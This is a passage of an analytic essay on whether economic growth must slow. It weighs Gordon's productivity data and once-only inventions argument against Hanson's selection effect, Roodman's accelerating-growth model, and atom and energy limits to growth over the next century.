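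Such changes raise the growth rate only while they are under way. Suppose electric motors make a factory 20% more productive, and factories install them at a steady pace over twenty years. Productivity then grows by about 0.9% a year during that period. Afterwards the factories stay 20% more productive, but growth falls back unless another invention of similar importance takes over. Gordon argues that none has.

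### Productivity since 1972

His main evidence is labour productivity, the output of the whole US economy per hour of work.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.3% |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4% |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5% |
| 2004–2012 | 1.3% |

Gordon attributes the fast growth before 1972 to the second industrial revolution and the revival of 1996–2004 to computers and the internet. If productivity had stayed on its 1948–1972 trend, an hour of work in 2012 would have produced $83.20 (in 2005 dollars). On the 1972–1996 trend, it would have produced $49.60. The actual figure was $53.90, so the revival closed only about 13% of the gap between the two trends.

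Gordon's gloomiest forecasts rest instead on "headwinds" such as an ageing population, poor schools, inequality and debt, which he expects to hold growth down further. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), he adds that he doesn't need to predict a new slowdown in innovation, because innovation had already slowed four decades earlier.

The timing fits the once-only argument, but also other explanations. Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013) argues that this kind of pessimism mistakes political failures, in distributing income and maintaining demand, for failures of innovation. The economist Cochrane (2012) points out that ideas now reach other researchers in a week instead of months, and he hopes growth will return to 2.5%.

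Another reply is that great inventions take a long time to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David counted almost four decades between Thomas Edison's first power station in Manhattan, in 1882, and the surge in productivity that electricity brought in the early 1920s. On this view, growth was slow in the 1970s and 1980s because computers had not yet had time to raise productivity. Gordon grants that David was right to expect a surge, but notes that it lasted only eight years. Those eight years still count against a strict version of Gordon's argument, because productivity grew slightly faster than it had before 1972 even though travel did not get faster.

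Productivity growth then slowed again. Gordon and Sayed estimate that it averaged only 1.1% a year in the business sector from 2010 to 2019, compared with 2.5% from 1950 to 2009. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet between Gordon and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029.

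Gordon now looks likely to lose. Nonfarm business productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It now needs to grow by only about 1% a year until the end of 2029 for Brynjolfsson to win. The pandemic doesn't explain much of the improvement, because the large swing in productivity during those years went up and then down again. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, considers that swing mostly a measurement error.

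Losing the bet would not prove Gordon wrong, since 2.2% is below the postwar average. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* also warns against counting on a boom too early. It says the Congressional Budget Office began doing this in February 2026 by assuming that AI will raise output per worker.

### Hanson's selection effect

In *How Big Future Change?*, Hanson replies that the variables that changed most in the past will generally not be the ones that change most next. His reply holds even if every variable on Gordon's list has stopped for good, because the overall rate of change can stay the same while those variables slow down.

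Suppose there are 100 variables, each of which can make one large change and then never moves again. In every century, each variable that hasn't yet moved has a 10% chance of doing so. On average, ten move in the first century and nine of the remaining 90 in the second, so the total amount of change falls only slightly. Someone who listed the important variables after the first century, and included only the ten that had just moved, would wrongly predict no more large changes.

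| Century | Unmoved variables at the start | Large changes during the century |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 10 |
| 2nd | 90 | 9 |
| 3rd | 81 | 8.1 |
| 5th | 66 | 6.6 |
| 8th | 48 | 4.8 |

This reply is weaker over longer periods. After seven centuries, fewer than half of the variables remain unmoved, and the eighth century has less than half as much change as the first. Only new variables can prevent this decline. The share of homes with an internet connection, for instance, could not change in 1900 because there was no internet. If five new variables appear each century, the number of large changes per century falls from ten towards five. In the long run, it settles at the number of new variables per century, whatever the chance that each one moves, because variables cannot keep moving faster than new ones appear.

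The assumption that all variables are equally likely to move also favours Hanson. If half of the variables instead have an 18% chance of moving per century and the other half only 2%, ten still move in the first century, but only 8.4 in the second and 3.1 in the eighth, because most of the variables with the higher chance move early. This resembles Gordon's view that the best inventions came first.

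Better research methods have the opposite effect because they raise the chances. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of innovation with lasting effects on growth from those whose effect fades once everyone has them. One kind is a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which many industries build on and which would add new variables in the example. The other is an invention that improves the process of inventing, which would raise the 10% chance. Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both.

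Hanson proposed a historical test of the selection effect. A historian would list the variables that changed most between the years 500 and 1000, as people in 1000 would have seen them, and check whether those variables changed more or less between 1000 and 1500. The historian would repeat this for many times and places. Hanson reported no result, and it is unclear whether anyone has since run the test.

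The test would need a comparison group. If ten of 100 variables changed greatly each century purely by chance, and any variable could do so repeatedly, on average only one of the first ten would change greatly again in the second century, even though none had reached a limit and the total had not fallen. So if the variables that changed most in 500–1000 later slowed down, overall change could have either held steady or slowed. To tell which, the historian would have to measure the other variables too, including ones that nobody in the year 1000 thought worth recording.

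### How much the new variables matter

Counting large changes treats them all as equally important. If the nine changes of the second century matter half as much on average as the ten of the first, the count falls by 10% but the total amount of change falls by 55%.

Gordon uses a thought experiment to argue that recent inventions matter less than earlier ones. He asks audiences whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002, or keep those inventions and give up running water and indoor toilets. The answer is obvious, but the question compares one of the best inventions from a thirty-year burst with the products of a single decade. It also favours necessities. People would give up running water before food, but that wouldn't show that little of importance has happened since the invention of farming.

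National accounts weigh changes by what people spend. Gordon calculates that electronic entertainment, communications and information technology made up only about 7% of US output in 2014, so even very fast progress there had a limited effect on the total. Spending doesn't measure the value of free services, but Gordon replies that it has never measured such benefits, including the clearing of horse manure from city streets. Spending also leaves out much of Hanson's list, such as the end of slavery and the more equal treatment of women. Productivity figures are therefore evidence about only part of the total change, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the rest.

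Gordon thinks people can judge inventions in advance. He cites writers who, in 1863, 1875, 1900, 1939 and 1949, accurately described many of the major inventions of the next 50 to 100 years. He invites readers to compare those inventions with the ones optimists now expect, such as small robots and driverless cars. But he chose these forecasts knowing which had come true. His earlier paper mentions one that failed, a forecast from the late 1940s that every family would soon own a vertical-takeoff aircraft.

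A fairer check would choose the variables and their weights in advance. Researchers could ask a random sample of people today which variables matter most to them, and store the answers. In 2060 they could ask another sample which changes since 2026 had mattered most, then count how many involved variables on the stored list. If most did not, a list of variables near their limits would have been a poor guide to the total amount of change. The check would still be imperfect, because people in 2060 would judge the changes by values that those changes had helped shape.

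### A limit on the whole economy

A limit on the total would avoid the problem of choosing variables. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, derives one from the number of atoms in the galaxy, adapting a calculation by Hanson. He assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year, so that it doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times as large as it is now. Our galaxy contains at most about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. Karnofsky can imagine technology that would allow this but wouldn't bet on it. He concludes that growth must eventually slow down, unless a catastrophe ends it first, and that it might speed up dramatically before then.

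The number of atoms is not strictly a limit on economic value, because people can come to value the same matter more. One computer program can be worth far more than another of the same length. Limits on energy are firmer. Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, cites the physicist Tom Murphy, who calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or about tenfold each century, it would match the sun's total output within 1,350 years.

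### Efficiency ceilings and bottlenecks

Vinding also points to much closer limits. Electric pumps and motors are already about 90% efficient, so they can improve by a factor of at most 1.11. He makes the same point about solar cells. He argues that many technologies can't become ten or a hundred times more efficient, and gives this as one reason to doubt that economic growth will explode.

These ceilings limit output per unit of energy, not total output. An economy can still build more motors after motors reach their maximum efficiency. Murphy calculates that energy use could grow by a factor of up to about 3,000 before it matched the sunlight on all of Earth's land.

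How much a limit on one variable restricts total change depends on whether anything else can do the same job. Suppose each unit of output takes an hour of computing and an hour of physical work, and neither can replace the other. If computers become infinitely fast, a unit takes one hour instead of two, so output doubles. It then stops growing until someone speeds up the physical work. If people can switch to products that need only computing, output can keep growing. Hanson's example adds up the changes and leaves out such bottlenecks, so it may understate how much a few stuck variables limit the total.

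### Roodman's model of accelerating growth

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, looked at the total directly, using estimates of the world's economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over most of that time, a larger economy also grew faster. In its simplest form, his model is

growth rate = a × (size of economy)^B

where *a* and *B* are positive numbers. If *B* were zero, growth would be exponential. If *B* is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the first takes 1,000 years, the next ones take 500, 250 and 125, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

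The feedback comes from technology. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1, and output is 1. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because twice the inputs are combined with technology that is twice as good. Investing four times as much as before then raises each from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36, a ninefold increase. Traditional models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society spends on research.

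Roodman's fitted model, which includes random shocks, gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a range of 16 years either way. He takes this as a sign that growth is unstable and could either surge or collapse, not that output will actually become infinite. In a version where the economy uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then crashes.

The model fits recent history badly. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data up to one date and used it to forecast output at the next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while every figure since 1990 was low. Vinding takes this as a strong sign that the model no longer describes the world economy. Roodman thinks the recent slowdown could also be a pause of a century or so, since earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

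He acknowledges an awkward precedent. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and, apparently as a joke, gave 13 November 2026 as the date it would reach infinity. Population growth had begun to slow by the end of the 1960s, and the date has now passed.

Gordon and Roodman both see slower growth in recent decades but extrapolate in opposite directions. Gordon tracks income per person in the leading country from 1300 and finds that its growth rose and then fell. He extends the decline with a curve, which he calls a fantasy, that falls back to 0.2% a year by 2100. Roodman tracks world output, which also reflects population growth and poor countries catching up, over a period about seventeen times as long. On that scale, the slowdown is a small departure from a very long acceleration.

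*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) raises several objections to models of explosive growth, which it defines as 30% a year. One is that research is getting harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth constant. Another is that people who have enough of one product want different ones, and knowing how to make pizza is of limited use in making hamburgers. A third is that growth will run into bottlenecks like the physical work in the example above. The essay predicts that AI will speed up growth considerably for a while, as a series of S-curves, but not to a sustained 30% a year.

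Even if research gets harder, overall growth may not slow, because a richer economy can pay for more research. In Roodman's models, growth can still explode when ideas become harder to find. Much depends on whether AI can replace human researchers, since engineers can copy software much faster than the human population grows. Princeton's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026) warns that self-reinforcing growth and growth held back by weak links could be "for many years difficult to distinguish".

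### A distant limit and the next hundred years

Karnofsky's limit cannot settle this dispute. A century of 2% growth multiplies the economy by about 7. A century of 30% growth would multiply it by about 250 billion, which is still far below 10⁷⁰, and reaching his limit at that rate would take about 600 years. The number of atoms therefore rules out endless growth at any steady percentage rate, but it allows stagnation, steady growth or explosive growth over the next hundred years.

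The energy limits are close enough to examine in more detail. The table gives Murphy's figures, as reported by Vinding, and shows how long energy use would take to reach the same limits if it grew by 30% a year.

| Energy use equal to | Growing by 2.3% a year | Growing by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on all of Earth's land | under 350 years | about 31 years |
| Sunlight on the whole Earth | 400 years | about 35 years |
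| Everything the sun gives off | 1,350 years | about 120 years |
| Everything the galaxy's stars give off | 2,500 years | about 220 years |

(The last row is too generous, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.)

Growth at today's rates would not reach any of these limits within the next century, but explosive growth would reach the first two. Fusion could supply more energy than sunlight, but using that much on Earth would heat the planet. Anyone who expects 30% growth to last more than a few decades must therefore also expect either industry to move into space or output to grow much faster than energy use.
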